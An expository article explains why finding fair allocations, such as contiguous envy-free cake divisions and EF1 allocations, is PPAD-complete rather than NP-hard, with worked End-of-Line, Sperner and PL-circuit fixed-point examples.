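# PPAD membership in fair division: why finding a fair allocation can be hard without being NP-hard

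## Fair allocations that always exist, and the class PPAD

Fair division studies how to share a resource among people who value it differently. Many of its central results are existence theorems, which prove that every input of a certain kind has at least one fair allocation. But for several basic problems, nobody knows a method that finds such an allocation quickly on every input. The usual evidence that a problem is hard is a proof of NP-hardness, but these problems almost certainly have no such proof. Computer scientists have had more success with PPAD, a class that Christos Papadimitriou introduced in the 1990s for search problems that always have an answer. A problem in PPAD is, in a precise sense, no harder than finding the end of a path in a very large graph.

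### Cakes, envy and prices

In cake cutting, the resource is the interval [0, 1], which can represent a strip of land or a day's use of a machine. Each of n agents has a valuation Vᵢ that assigns a number to every piece of the cake. In the standard case, agent i has a density function that is constant between finitely many breakpoints, and the value of a piece is the area under this function over the piece. The whole cake is worth 1 to every agent. A contiguous division makes n − 1 cuts and gives each agent a single interval. Kawase, Roy and Sanpui (2026), in *PPAD-Completeness of Contiguous Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Additive Valuations*, motivate this restriction with land and time slots, where a share made of scattered parts may be of little use. The task includes choosing the order of the agents along the cake.

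A division that gives piece Xᵢ to agent i is envy-free if Vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Xⱼ) for every pair of agents i and j, meaning that no agent values another's piece above its own. A weaker version, ε-envy-freeness, allows a shortfall of up to ε. For example, suppose one agent values the cake evenly and another cares only about the right half. If the first gets [0, t] and the second gets [t, 1], the first has no envy when t is at least 1/2 and the second has none when t is at most 3/4, so any cut from 1/2 to 3/4 is envy-free. With more agents, it is much less obvious that an envy-free division exists, but Walter Stromquist proved in 1980 that one always does under mild assumptions. *Rental Harmony* (Su, 1999) gives another proof, which also shows that housemates can always split the rent over the rooms so that each prefers a different room, again under mild assumptions.

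Prices can also produce fair allocations. Suppose each agent i starts with an endowment eᵢ of goods and has a utility function over bundles of goods. At a price vector p, agent i sells the endowment and buys the best bundle xᵢ whose cost p·xᵢ is at most p·eᵢ. A competitive equilibrium consists of prices and bundles such that every agent gets a best affordable bundle and the bundles together use up exactly the available goods. If all agents have the same budget, the outcome is also envy-free, because each agent could have afforded any other agent's bundle. For example, suppose two agents have one unit of money each, and the first values bread at 2 and wine at 1, while the second values bread at 1 and wine at 2. If there is one loaf and one bottle, each priced at one unit, the first agent buys the loaf, the second buys the bottle, and nothing remains. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved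 in 1954 that equilibrium prices exist under broad conditions. Researchers also study competitive equilibria for chores, which agents want to avoid.

Some proofs of these theorems set up a continuous map whose fixed points (the points that the map leaves where they are) correspond to fair allocations or equilibrium prices, and then apply a theorem that guarantees a fixed point. Others use a parity argument, in which a certain count must be even, so one known object implies a second. Neither kind of proof gives a fast way to find the object. Stromquist showed in 2008 that when each of three or more agents must receive a contiguous piece of cake, no finite protocol finds an envy-free division in the Robertson–Webb model. In that model, an algorithm can learn about the valuations only by asking agents to value a piece or to mark off a piece of a given value. The result does not apply when the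 input gives the densities in full. A finite method then exists, and the open question is how fast a method can be.

### Search problems, reductions and TFNP

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n. A running time of n³ qualifies and 2ⁿ does not, and theorists use this as their working definition of "fast". The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding a fair allocation is instead a search problem: given an input x, find a y that stands in a specified relation to x, or report that there is none. In an NP search problem, valid answers are short and can be checked in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks for a choice of true or false for each variable that makes a given logical formula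 true, though some formulas have no such choice.

Theorists compare two search problems A and B using reductions. A reduction from A to B consists of two polynomial-time maps. The instance map f turns an input x of A into an input f(x) of B. The solution map g takes x and any valid answer y to f(x), and returns a valid answer g(x, y) to x. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, which translates the input with f, solves it, and translates the answer back with g. Goldberg (2019), in *NP search problems, and total search problems*, gives the simple example of reducing factoring in base 10 to factoring in base 2, where f rewrites the number in binary and g rewrites the factors in decimal. The solution map must handle every valid answer to f(x), and meeting this requirement is much of the work when B has many answers, as in cake cutting.

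A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Theorists have proved thousands of problems NP-complete, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

A total search problem is one in which every input has at least one valid answer. Nimrod Megiddo and Papadimitriou defined TFNP in 1991 as the class of total search problems whose answers are short and can be checked in polynomial time. Factoring is a member, since every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation. Totality alone does not put a problem in TFNP. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, in which a shortest tour through a set of cities always exists, but nobody knows an efficient way to check that a given tour is the shortest.

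Contiguous envy-free cake cutting meets both conditions. To check an answer, we compute each agent's value for each piece and compare. To see that a short answer exists, suppose we fix the order of the agents and, for each cut, the two neighbouring breakpoints it falls between. The value of every piece is then a linear function of the cut positions, so each choice of order and breakpoints turns envy-freeness into a system of linear inequalities. Any such system that has a solution has one in fractions of moderate length, and at least one of the systems has a solution because an envy-free division exists. Trying all the systems in turn is therefore a correct algorithm, but with ten agents and fifty breakpoints in total there are about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ of them.

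No problem in TFNP can be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which hardly any complexity theorist expects. TFNP also doesn't seem to have hardest problems, because a problem is total only if every input has a solution, and there is no general way to check this from the problem's description. Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument*, proposed sorting total problems by the argument that proves a solution exists, and looking for the hardest problems within each group.

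### End-of-Line and PPAD

The argument behind PPAD starts from the fact that every finite graph has an even number of nodes with an odd number of edges. This is because adding up the edges at all the nodes counts each edge twice, so the total is even. Papadimitriou illustrates it with chess players who remember every game they have ever played. If you have played an odd number of games, somebody else has too. To find such a person, all players first pair off their own games, the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, which leaves your last game without a partner. You start with your opponent in that game. If they have also played an odd number of games, you are done. If not, you look up the game they paired with the one that led you to them, go to the other player in that game, and repeat. The walk always ends at another player with an odd number of games, but it may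 take as long as going through all the games of chess ever played.

End-of-Line is the corresponding search in a directed graph. The nodes are all strings of n bits, and two Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, describe the edges. The circuit S computes a successor for each node and the circuit P computes a predecessor. An edge runs from x to a different node y exactly when S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Each node therefore has at most one edge coming in and one going out, and the graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated nodes. The input must satisfy P(0ⁿ) = 0ⁿ ≠ S(0ⁿ), which marks the all-zero string as the known start of a path. The task is to find a node x for which

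P(S(x)) ≠ x, or S(P(x)) ≠ x and x ≠ 0ⁿ.

The first condition holds at nodes where a path ends, and the second holds at nodes where a path starts, except the known starting node. If the two circuits disagree about an edge, the node at the break also counts as an answer, so every pair of circuits of the required form has an answer.

With three bits, the graph has eight nodes, labeled 0 to 7. Suppose one path runs 0 → 5 → 3 → 7, another runs 2 → 6, and nodes 1 and 4 are isolated. S maps a node without a successor to itself, and P maps a node without a predecessor to itself.

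| x | S(x) | P(x) | P(S(x)) | S(P(x)) | Position in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (000) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | known source, not an answer |
| 1 (001) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | isolated |
| 2 (010) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | another source: an answer |
| 3 (011) | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | inside a path |
| 4 (100) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | isolated |
| 5 (101) | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | inside a path |
| 6 (110) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | end of a path: an answer |
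| 7 (111) | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | end of a path: an answer |

The valid answers are 7, 2 and 6. The existence argument follows the path from 0 to its far end, 7, but an algorithm that finds 2 or 6 instead has also solved the problem. Isolated nodes do not count as answers, and nodes on a cycle would not either.

With eight nodes, one can look at all of them. With n bits there are 2ⁿ nodes, although the circuits that describe the graph may have only a few thousand gates. For n = 100 that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ nodes, and a computer that inspected a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years. Following the path from 0ⁿ is no better in the worst case, because the path can run through every node. A small circuit that adds 1 to a binary number, for instance, gives the path 0, 1, 2, …, 2ⁿ − 1. The end of that path is obvious from how the circuit works, but other paths can visit the nodes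 in an order that looks scrambled. Nobody knows how to find an end in such cases substantially faster than by brute force, though nobody has proved that it is impossible.

The freedom to return any end of any path matters. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, start from a variant that accepts only the far end of the path from 0ⁿ, which in the example would be 7. Papadimitriou had shown that this variant is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, no matter how long it runs. As far as anyone knows, the variant also falls outside TFNP, because one can quickly check that a given node ends some path, but there is no evident short proof that this path starts at 0ⁿ.

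PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument on a directed graph", is the class of total search problems that reduce to End-of-Line in polynomial time. A proof that a fair division problem is in PPAD therefore consists of an instance map, which turns the agents' valuations into a pair of circuits S and P, and a solution map, which turns any end of a path into a fair allocation. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD reduces to it. Because reductions can be composed, it is enough to show that End-of-Line reduces to it. A problem that is both in PPAD and PPAD-hard is PPAD-complete. All PPAD-complete problems reduce to one another, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give polynomial-time algorithms for the rest.

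### From fixed points to paths

Existence proofs in fair division often rely on a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer published in 1911: if D is a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex subset of n-dimensional space, then every continuous function f from D to itself has a fixed point, a point x in D with f(x) = x. This is easy to see in one dimension. The graph of a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself starts on or above the diagonal y = x and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The proof is harder in higher dimensions, and one way to do it is to follow a path.

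Sperner's lemma, a statement about colourings, links End-of-Line to Brouwer's theorem. Suppose we divide a triangle into small triangles and colour each of their corners 0, 1 or 2. If the big triangle's three corners have different colours, and every point on a side has the colour of one of that side's ends, then some small triangle has all three colours. To find one, we treat every edge between a 0 and a 1 as a door. After a small extension of the triangulation, there is only one door on the outside, and we enter through it. If the third corner of the triangle behind the door has colour 2, the search is over. Otherwise that triangle has exactly one other door, which leads to the next triangle. The walk cannot revisit a triangle or leave through the outer boundary, so it must stop at a triangle with three colours. With triangles as nodes and doors as edges, this is an End-of-Line graph. To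 prove Brouwer's theorem for a continuous function f from the big triangle to itself, we give each point the colour of a corner of the big triangle from which f moves it away. In a small triangle with all three colours, f moves nearby points away from all three corners of the big triangle, which a continuous function can do only if it hardly moves them. As the small triangles shrink, such places close in on a fixed point.

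Computing approximate fixed points of this kind is PPAD-complete. The best-known PPAD-complete problem is from game theory: computing a Nash equilibrium. This is a choice of strategy for every player, possibly a randomised one, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium, which follows from Brouwer's theorem. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and separately Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng, proved that computing one is PPAD-complete. Hollender (2021), in *Structural Results for Total Search Complexity Classes*, calls this perhaps the most celebrated result in the field. Many completeness proofs for markets and other economic models followed it.

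In some games with three or more players, every equilibrium involves irrational numbers, which a computer cannot write out in full. Claims of PPAD membership therefore usually concern approximate solutions, as Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2023) note in *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions*. They argue that this is unsatisfactory for problems that have exact solutions in fractions. Cake cutting with piecewise-constant densities is one such problem, and finding an exact contiguous envy-free division is in PPAD. In October 2026, Kawase and colleagues settled an open question by proving that the problem is also PPAD-hard for additive valuations, the standard model.

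## Checking that NP-hardness is the wrong target

A problem in TFNP is almost certainly not NP-hard. The argument is short and relies on the same properties that one has to check before placing a problem in TFNP. It also explains why small changes to a fair division problem can make it NP-hard.

### Why a total problem is unlikely to be NP-hard

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in co-NP if every "no" does. A satisfying assignment proves that a logical formula is satisfiable. The obvious proof that a formula is unsatisfiable goes through all 2ⁿ assignments of its n variables, and nobody knows a kind of proof that is always short. If one existed, satisfiability would be in co-NP, and because every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability, NP would equal co-NP.

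Megiddo and Papadimitriou (1991) observed in *On total functions, existence theorems and computational complexity* that an NP-hard problem in TFNP would supply short proofs of unsatisfiability. Suppose satisfiability reduces to a problem in TFNP, say contiguous envy-free cake cutting. The instance map f turns a formula φ into a cake with valuations, and the solution map g turns any envy-free division y of that cake into a correct answer for φ, either a satisfying assignment or "unsatisfiable". Now take an unsatisfiable φ.

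1. The cake f(φ) has an envy-free division y of polynomial length, because the problem is in TFNP.
2. The answer g(φ, y) must be correct. Since φ has no satisfying assignment, g(φ, y) is "unsatisfiable".
3. Anyone who receives y can compute f(φ), check that y is an envy-free division of it, compute g(φ, y) and read the result. All of this takes polynomial time.
4. Nobody can produce such a y for a satisfiable formula, because g must return a correct answer for every valid division.

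The division y is therefore a short proof that φ is unsatisfiable. If φ has 300 variables, the list of cuts in y would show that none of its roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments satisfies it.

This reduction solves only one cake. A more general reduction is an algorithm for satisfiability that calls a cake-cutting subroutine many times and chooses later cakes based on earlier answers. Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1988) had already dealt with this case for local search problems in *How Easy Is Local Search?*, and remarked that their proof extends to any total problem with checkable answers. The proof of unsatisfiability is now a transcript of every input to the subroutine and the answer it returned. To check the transcript, we rerun the algorithm and confirm at each call that the listed input is the one the algorithm has just computed and that the listed answer is valid for it. The transcript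 is short because a polynomial-time algorithm makes polynomially many calls, each on an input of polynomial length. A call may have several valid answers, but the algorithm must reach the right conclusion with any of them, so a transcript that passes these checks and ends in "unsatisfiable" proves that the formula is unsatisfiable.

The argument assumes that NP and co-NP differ, which is believed but unproven. It gives no algorithm for cake cutting, and it rules out only NP-hardness as evidence that the problem is hard. Factoring is also in TFNP, yet much of modern cryptography relies on nobody being able to do it quickly. A total problem can still be PPAD-hard, too.

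### What to check before placing a problem in TFNP

Every input must have a valid answer. Envy-freeness fails this test when two agents want a single indivisible item. *Contiguous Cake Cutting* (Goldberg, Hollender and Suksompong, 2019) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether an envy-free allocation exists when indivisible items lie in a row and each agent gets a block of consecutive items. This holds even if every agent values each item at 0 or 1 and all agents want the same number of items.

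We can again guarantee that a fair allocation exists if we either weaken the fairness condition or restrict the inputs. One weaker condition is envy-freeness up to one item (EF1), which requires that any envy disappear once we remove some single item from the envied agent's bundle. Ayumi Igarashi proved in 2023 that a contiguous EF1 allocation always exists. For restricted inputs, Javier Marenco and Tomás Tetzlaff showed in 2014 that a contiguous envy-free allocation always exists if each item has value to at most one agent.

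Some valid answer must also be short. This can fail because the answers are irrational, but fractions and even whole numbers can also be too long. A circuit that starts with 2 and squares it 50 times has only 50 multiplication gates, yet its output has about 10¹⁵ binary digits. Hollender therefore limits how many multiplications of two variable quantities can follow one another in a circuit. Circuits that multiply only by constants do not have this problem.

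Finally, there must be a fast way to check an answer. EF1 is easy to check. For each pair of agents, remove from the second agent's bundle the item the first agent values most, then check that the first agent values their own bundle at least as much as what is left. Optimisation problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, often fail this test. *Contiguous Allocation of Indivisible Items on a Path* (Kawase, Roy and Sanpui, 2024) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a contiguous allocation can give every item to an agent who wants it, even if each agent wants at most four items and at most three agents want each item. Finding a contiguous allocation of maximum total value is therefore NP-hard, although every input has one.

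Such problems also arise outside fair division. *Total Functions in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Kleinberg, Korten and colleagues, 2021) studies several families of search problems that always have solutions but seem to lie beyond NP. One example is finding a string of bits that differs in many places from every codeword of an error-correcting code. The obvious way to check a solution is to compare it with every codeword, and there may be exponentially many.

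### Inputs that come with a promise

Some existence theorems apply only to inputs with a certain property. Brouwer's theorem, for example, requires a continuous function that maps its domain to itself. A circuit that computes x + 1 on the interval [0, 1] violates this condition and has no fixed point. If we assume that the input circuit meets the condition, we have a promise problem, in which an algorithm may do anything on inputs that violate the promise.

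A search problem can be NP-hard if a solution is guaranteed only by a promise about the input. Hollender's example is finding a satisfying assignment for a formula that is promised to be satisfiable. An algorithm for this task would solve satisfiability in general. We could run it on any formula with a time limit, check what it returns, and answer "unsatisfiable" if the check fails or time runs out. The argument about NP and co-NP fails here because an unsatisfiable formula violates the promise, so it has no valid answer that could serve as a proof of unsatisfiability.

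There are three ways to turn a promise problem into a total one:

- If a computer can check the promise quickly, we can add a dummy answer for the inputs that break it. With piecewise-constant valuations of a cake, for instance, it is easy to check that no density is negative and that the whole cake is worth 1.
- We can sometimes build the property into the input. If a circuit should map [0, 1]ⁿ to itself, we replace each output z with max(0, min(1, z)). This leaves a well-behaved circuit unchanged and forces any other circuit's outputs back into the domain.
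- We can accept evidence of a broken promise as an answer. Suppose the input states a number L and promises that the function's values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. Two points that break this bound then count as a solution.

The last method can make the problem harder, because an algorithm must return a valid output even on inputs that break the promise. A hardness proof for the extended problem may therefore not carry over to the original. It does carry over when the reduction produces only inputs that keep the promise.

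### How a small change brings NP-hardness back

Contiguous envy-free cake cutting passes all the checks as long as the order of the agents along the cake is part of the answer. If the input fixes the order, an envy-free division may not exist. In the earlier example, one agent values the cake evenly and the other cares only about the right half. Suppose the second agent must take the left piece. If the cut is at t, the agent on the right is free of envy only when t is at most 1/2, and the agent on the left only when t is at least 3/4. No cut satisfies both agents, although many do in the opposite order.

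Goldberg and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether an envy-free division exists in a given order. They reduce from 3-SAT, which asks whether the variables in a list of clauses can be set so that every clause contains at least one true literal. Each clause has three literals, which are variables or their negations. Every clause gets its own region of the cake and three agents, one for each literal. The region contains nine blocks, which belong to the agents in the order 1, 2, 3, repeated three times, and each block is worth 0.24 to its owner. Each agent's remaining value of 0.28 lies in a single block in the region for its literal's variable.

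The construction is meant to have two cuts in each clause region and one in each variable region. With two cuts, at least one of the clause's three agents gets no more than one block, worth 0.24. That agent would envy anyone who received the whole 0.28 block, so a cut must go through that block. In each variable region, the blocks for the variable and its negation lie in different places, so one cut cannot go through both. Setting a literal to true when the cut goes through its blocks therefore gives a consistent assignment that satisfies every clause.

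This construction needs a further condition to prove NP-hardness, because the cake has an envy-free division whether or not the formula is satisfiable. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every envy-free division puts more cuts in the clause and variable regions than intended. The fixed order, together with extra agents who value the stretches between the regions, prevents this. With m clauses and k variables, any division makes 4m + 3k cuts. Under the fixed order, envy-freeness forces at least 2m + 2k of them outside the clause and variable regions, which leaves at most 2m + k inside, or two for each clause and one for each variable.

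The same construction gives NP-hardness if the input requires one particular agent to get the leftmost piece, or requires a cut at a particular point, as when a road crosses a piece of land. The results still hold if the division may leave envy of up to 0.01. But more constraints do not always make the problem harder. If the input fixes all the cuts, a standard matching algorithm finds an envy-free assignment of the pieces or shows that there is none.

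A fixed order has a similar effect on EF1 allocations of items in a row. Kawase and colleagues give an example with four items and two agents, where agent 1 wants all four items and agent 2 wants only the first two. If agent 1 must be on the left, there are five possible allocations.

| Items for agent 1 | Agent 1's value: own bundle / other bundle | Agent 2's value: own bundle / other bundle | Who has too much envy |
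|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 / 4 | 2 / 0 | agent 1 |
| first | 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 | agent 1 |
| first two | 2 / 2 | 0 / 2 | agent 2 |
| first three | 3 / 1 | 0 / 2 | agent 2 |
| all four | 4 / 0 | 0 / 2 | agent 2 |

In every row, someone is at least two items behind, so removing one item is not enough. In the opposite order, agent 2 can take the first two items and agent 1 the last two, and nobody envies anyone.

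Their NP-hardness proof also starts from 3-SAT. Each variable has three items in a row. The agent for the variable wants the left two, and the agent for its negation wants the right two. The literal whose agent gets the middle item is true. Each clause has seven items that three further agents all want, so an EF1 allocation must split them 3, 2 and 2. The position of the block of three corresponds to one of the clause's literals, whose agent wants exactly those three items. EF1 then requires that agent to have two wanted items already, which means that its literal is true.

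Fixing the order makes this problem harder, even though it leaves one order to consider instead of n! orders. Most other goals become easier when the order is fixed. The table shows the complexity of each goal for contiguous allocations when agents value each item at 0 or 1.

| Goal | Order left open | Order fixed in the input |
|---|---|---|
| No envy | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| EF1 | always possible; PPAD-complete | NP-hard |
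| Every agent gets at least 1/n of their total value | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| All agents get the same value | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Maximum total value | NP-hard | polynomial time |

All the entries except the PPAD-completeness result come from *Contiguous Allocation of Indivisible Items on a Path* and the work it cites. Kawase and colleagues proved the PPAD-completeness result in October 2026. EF1 is the only goal in the table that is always achievable when the order is open but not when it is fixed.

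Asking for a particular solution instead of any solution can have the same effect. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has one in which each player's expected payoff reaches a given level. Finding an equilibrium that is best for the worse-off player is at least as hard, since we could then answer the decision question by comparing that player's payoff with the level. A best equilibrium exists, but we know of no fast way to check that no other equilibrium is better.

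Johnson and colleagues give an example in which finding some solution is trivial but finding a particular one is NP-hard. Each true-or-false assignment of a formula's n variables is read as a number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Satisfying assignments get a score of 0, and every other assignment gets its own number as its score. A local search starts at 2ⁿ − 1 and goes down by one as long as this lowers the score. Whatever the formula, 0 is a stopping point, so finding one is trivial. But the search from 2ⁿ − 1 stops at the first satisfying assignment it meets, and it reaches 0 only if no larger number satisfies the formula. Finding where this search stops therefore settles whether the formula is satisfiable.

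Forbidding some solutions can also restore NP-hardness. *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (2026) considers EF1 allocations whose bundles are almost contiguous. These always exist, and the paper suggests that finding one could be PPAD-complete. But if the algorithm must also avoid a blacklist of allocations, the problem becomes NP-complete in general, because the blacklist may rule out every allocation that would otherwise qualify.

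Claims that "fair division is NP-hard" and that "fair division is in PPAD" are therefore usually about different problems. The NP-hard problems are to decide whether an allocation with some extra property exists, or to find the best one, while the PPAD problems are to find any allocation of a kind that always exists. Even a fast algorithm for contiguous envy-free cake cutting would not let us decide whether an envy-free division exists with the agents in a given order, because the division it found might have them in a different order.

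## Writing a fair allocation as a fixed point of a max, min and linear circuit

A direct reduction from a fair division problem to End-of-Line needs a graph whose path ends correspond to fair allocations, and circuits that compute its edges. It is often easier to describe a fair allocation as a fixed point of a function built from additions, maxima, minima and multiplications by constants. A theorem in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points* (Etessami and Yannakakis, 2010) then gives the graph.

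### PL arithmetic circuits and Linear-FIXP

A piecewise linear (PL) arithmetic circuit takes real numbers as inputs and passes them through gates. Each gate adds two numbers, subtracts one from the other, outputs the larger or the smaller of the two, or multiplies a number by a fixed rational constant. The space of inputs divides into regions with flat sides, and within each region every output is a linear function of the inputs plus a constant. The outputs are continuous functions of the inputs because every gate is continuous.

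Such a circuit can compute the value of a piece of cake. If an agent's density is 3/2 on the left half of the cake and 1/2 on the right half, the piece [0, t] is worth

V([0, t]) = 3/2 · min(t, 1/2) + 1/2 · max(0, t − 1/2).

Only the cut position t is a variable here. The densities and the breakpoint are constants that come with the input.

A small circuit can have an enormous number of linear regions. The function min(2x, 2 − 2x) needs three gates and has two linear regions on [0, 1], one where it rises and one where it falls. Feeding its output into a second copy of the circuit gives a function with four regions, and a chain of 30 copies has 90 gates and about a billion regions.

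The class Linear-FIXP consists of the search problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a PL arithmetic circuit. The reduction turns each input into a domain D, a bounded region defined by linear inequalities with rational coefficients, and a PL circuit that computes a function F from D to itself. The valid answers are the points x in D with F(x) = x. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that Linear-FIXP equals PPAD.

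The definition includes a promise that F maps D into itself, and it is not clear how to check this for an arbitrary circuit. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues point out that this is not a problem in a membership proof, because the proof reduces the problem to End-of-Line, which is total without any promise.

### A fixed point that iteration misses

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that these functions have fixed points, but applying a function over and over may not lead to one. Consider the following function on [0, 1]:

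F(x) = min(1, max(0, 3/2 − 2x)).

F equals 1 when x is at most 1/4, falls linearly to 0 at x = 3/4, and stays at 0 after that. A fixed point must lie on the sloping part, where x = 3/2 − 2x gives x = 1/2. If we start at 0 and apply F repeatedly, we alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Starting close to the fixed point doesn't help, because each step on the sloping part doubles the distance to 1/2. From 0.51 the sequence continues 0.48, 0.54, 0.42, 0.66, 0.18, 1, 0, 1.

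We instead found the fixed point by picking the right piece of the function and solving a linear equation. This works for any PL circuit once we know a region that contains a fixed point. But a circuit can have exponentially many regions, and nobody knows a fast way to find the right one in general.

### Why the fixed points are in PPAD

Etessami and Yannakakis reduce the search for a fixed point of F to End-of-Line. They bound how steep F can be, follow a path on a fine grid to a point that F hardly moves, and use linear programming to turn this point into an exact fixed point.

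Suppose F has d variables and that, in every region, each coefficient is a fraction whose numerator and denominator have at most p bits. We measure the distance between two points by their largest difference in any coordinate. Within a region, F stretches distances by a factor of at most L = d · 2ᵖ. The bound also holds for points in different regions, because the line segment between them passes through a series of regions and neighbouring pieces agree where they meet. The number L, called a Lipschitz constant of F, can be very large, but it has only polynomially many bits. For example, a circuit that doubles its input 50 times has a Lipschitz constant of about 10¹⁵, which takes 51 bits to write down. A grid fine enough for such a function has a huge number of points, but the coordinates of each point are still short.

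To construct the path, Etessami and Yannakakis first transfer the problem to a simplex, the set of points whose coordinates x₀, …, x_d are non-negative and add up to 1. They then apply Sperner's lemma as in the triangle, with one colour for each coordinate. Each corner of a small cell is coloured by a coordinate that F lowers there. The walk through the doors ends at a cell with all d + 1 colours, so for each coordinate, the cell has a corner where F does not raise it. Because the cell is tiny and F is not too steep, F can raise that coordinate only slightly anywhere in the cell. If no coordinate rises by more than η, none can fall by more than dη, because the sum stays at 1. Every point in the cell is therefore almost fixed.

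A door is now a side with all the colours except the last. A short string identifies each cell, and the circuits S and P find its neighbours by evaluating F at only a few corners.

Directing the edges takes more care, because S and P receive only the current cell. Herbert Scarf's algorithm, which follows the same kind of path, also stores the door it entered by and uses it to choose the next step. If we added the entry door to the name of each node, every cell would appear twice, and the reversed copy of the starting cell would be a useless path end that is trivial to find. In two dimensions, a simple rule is to always go through a door with the same colour on the left, as Høgh (2023) describes in *Complexity of Total Search Problems*. Etessami and Yannakakis generalise this to any number of dimensions. They compare the order of the colours on the door with the order of the grid directions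 around the cell, and the edge leaves the cell if one of these permutations is even and the other is odd.

The path leads to a point y that F moves by at most ε, but such a point can be far from every fixed point. For example, the function f(x) = min(1, x + 0.001) on [0, 1] moves no point by more than 0.001, but its only fixed point is 1. The point 0 is therefore almost fixed, even though it is at distance 1 from the fixed point.

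Linear programming closes this gap if ε is small enough. A linear program asks for the minimum of a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and there are polynomial-time algorithms for it. We run the circuit on y and record which input was larger at each max gate and smaller at each min gate. Together with the inequalities for D, these comparisons form a system Ax ≤ b that describes the region around y, where F(x) = Cx + c for some matrix C and vector c. We then solve this linear program for a point x and a number z:

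minimise z subject to Ax ≤ b and −z ≤ (Cx + c − x)ᵢ ≤ z for every coordinate i.

The number z bounds how far F moves x. Since x = y and z = ε satisfy all the constraints, the minimum is at most ε. The minimum occurs at a corner of the feasible set, where the variables solve a system of linear equations with short coefficients. The minimum is therefore a fraction whose denominator is at most 2ᵐ, for some m that is polynomial in the size of the input. If we choose ε smaller than 1/2ᵐ at the start, the minimum must be 0, so x is an exact fixed point.

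With the function F from before and y = 0.51, the region is the interval from 1/4 to 3/4. The program minimises |3/2 − 3x| there, which gives x = 1/2 and z = 0. The function f shows why ε must be small. If ε = 0.001, y may be 0. In that point's region, f moves every point by exactly 0.001, so the program cannot reach z = 0. With any smaller ε, y must lie above 0.999, and the program returns the true fixed point 1.

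This completes the reduction. The instance map turns the PL circuit into S and P, and the solution map takes any path end and solves one linear program for the corresponding cell. It also follows that every PL circuit that maps its domain to itself has a fixed point whose coordinates are fractions of polynomial length.

### Why every PPAD problem has this form

For the other direction, it is enough to express a single PPAD-complete problem through the fixed points of PL circuits, because every problem in PPAD reduces to it. Etessami and Yannakakis use Nash equilibria of two-player games. Suppose a player currently plays strategy j with probability xⱼ, and let vⱼ be the expected payoff of strategy j against the opponent's current probabilities. In a two-player game, vⱼ is a sum of the opponent's probabilities multiplied by payoffs from the input, so it needs only linear gates. The update has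 two steps:

1. Add the payoffs to the probabilities, which gives hⱼ = xⱼ + vⱼ.
2. Find the number t for which the values max(hⱼ − t, 0) add up to 1, and make these values the new probabilities.

For instance, if a player plays each of two strategies with probability 0.5 and their payoffs are 0.6 and 0.2, then h = (1.1, 0.7) and t = 0.4. The better strategy's probability rises to 0.7, and the other's falls to 0.3.

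A PL circuit can compute t by first sorting the numbers hⱼ with max and min gates. If the sorted order is h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ …, then t is the maximum over l of (h₁ + … + h_l − 1)/l, where each division is by a constant.

At a fixed point, xⱼ = max(xⱼ + vⱼ − t, 0) for every strategy j. Every strategy played with positive probability therefore has a payoff of t, and every other strategy has a payoff of at most t. Neither player can gain by switching, so the fixed point is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium is a fixed point.

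When Papadimitriou introduced PPAD, he also connected End-of-Line more directly to piecewise-linear functions. He considered functions given by a grid and a fast program that computes how far, and in which direction, each grid point moves, with linear interpolation between grid points. He showed how to embed an End-of-Line graph in such a function so that a fixed point gives the end of a path. Etessami and Yannakakis added that finding an exact fixed point of such a function is in PPAD.

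### Why the circuit cannot multiply two variables

PL circuits can multiply a variable by a constant but not by another variable, and they cannot divide by a variable. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues illustrate the reason with this function on the interval [1, 2]:

y ↦ min(2, max(1, 2/y)).

When y is between 1 and 2, so is 2/y, and the max and min gates change nothing. A fixed point must satisfy y = 2/y, so the only one is √2. This number is irrational, but every PL circuit of the required kind has a rational fixed point. A gate that divides by a variable would therefore take us out of the class. So would a gate that multiplies two variables, because the function y + (2 − y·y)/4 also maps [1, 2] to itself and has √2 as its only fixed point. Allowing both kinds of gate gives the larger class FIXP, which suits problems with irrational solutions.

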